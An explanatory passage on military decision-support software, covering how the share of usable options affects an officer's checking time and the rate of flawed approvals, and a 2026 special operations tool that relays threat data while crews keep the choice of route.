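Suppose software lists 20 options in a minute, half of them are unusable, and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Checking the whole list takes 40 minutes, but checking from the top and stopping at the first usable option takes four minutes on average, or less if the ranking puts usable options first. If the officer misses the flaw in one of every ten unusable options, about 9 per cent of the approved plans will be flawed. That falls to about 1 per cent if 90 per cent of the options are usable. The share of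 usable options therefore affects both speed and safety, which a count of options per minute does not measure.

A US special operations tool reported in 2026 does less than the DASH software. It sends threat data to crews, but the reports don't describe it as choosing their routes. The crew know why they are flying, so they can decide what a new threat means for the mission. If a radar appears ahead, a crew on the way to warn a convoy may accept the risk and continue, while a crew that must not be noticed may turn back. The tool can send both crews the same warning without either purpose as an input. Someone still has to choose what counts as a threat. A display that shows only weapons would help a crew survive, but it wouldn't warn them about a sentry who could phone in a sighting.
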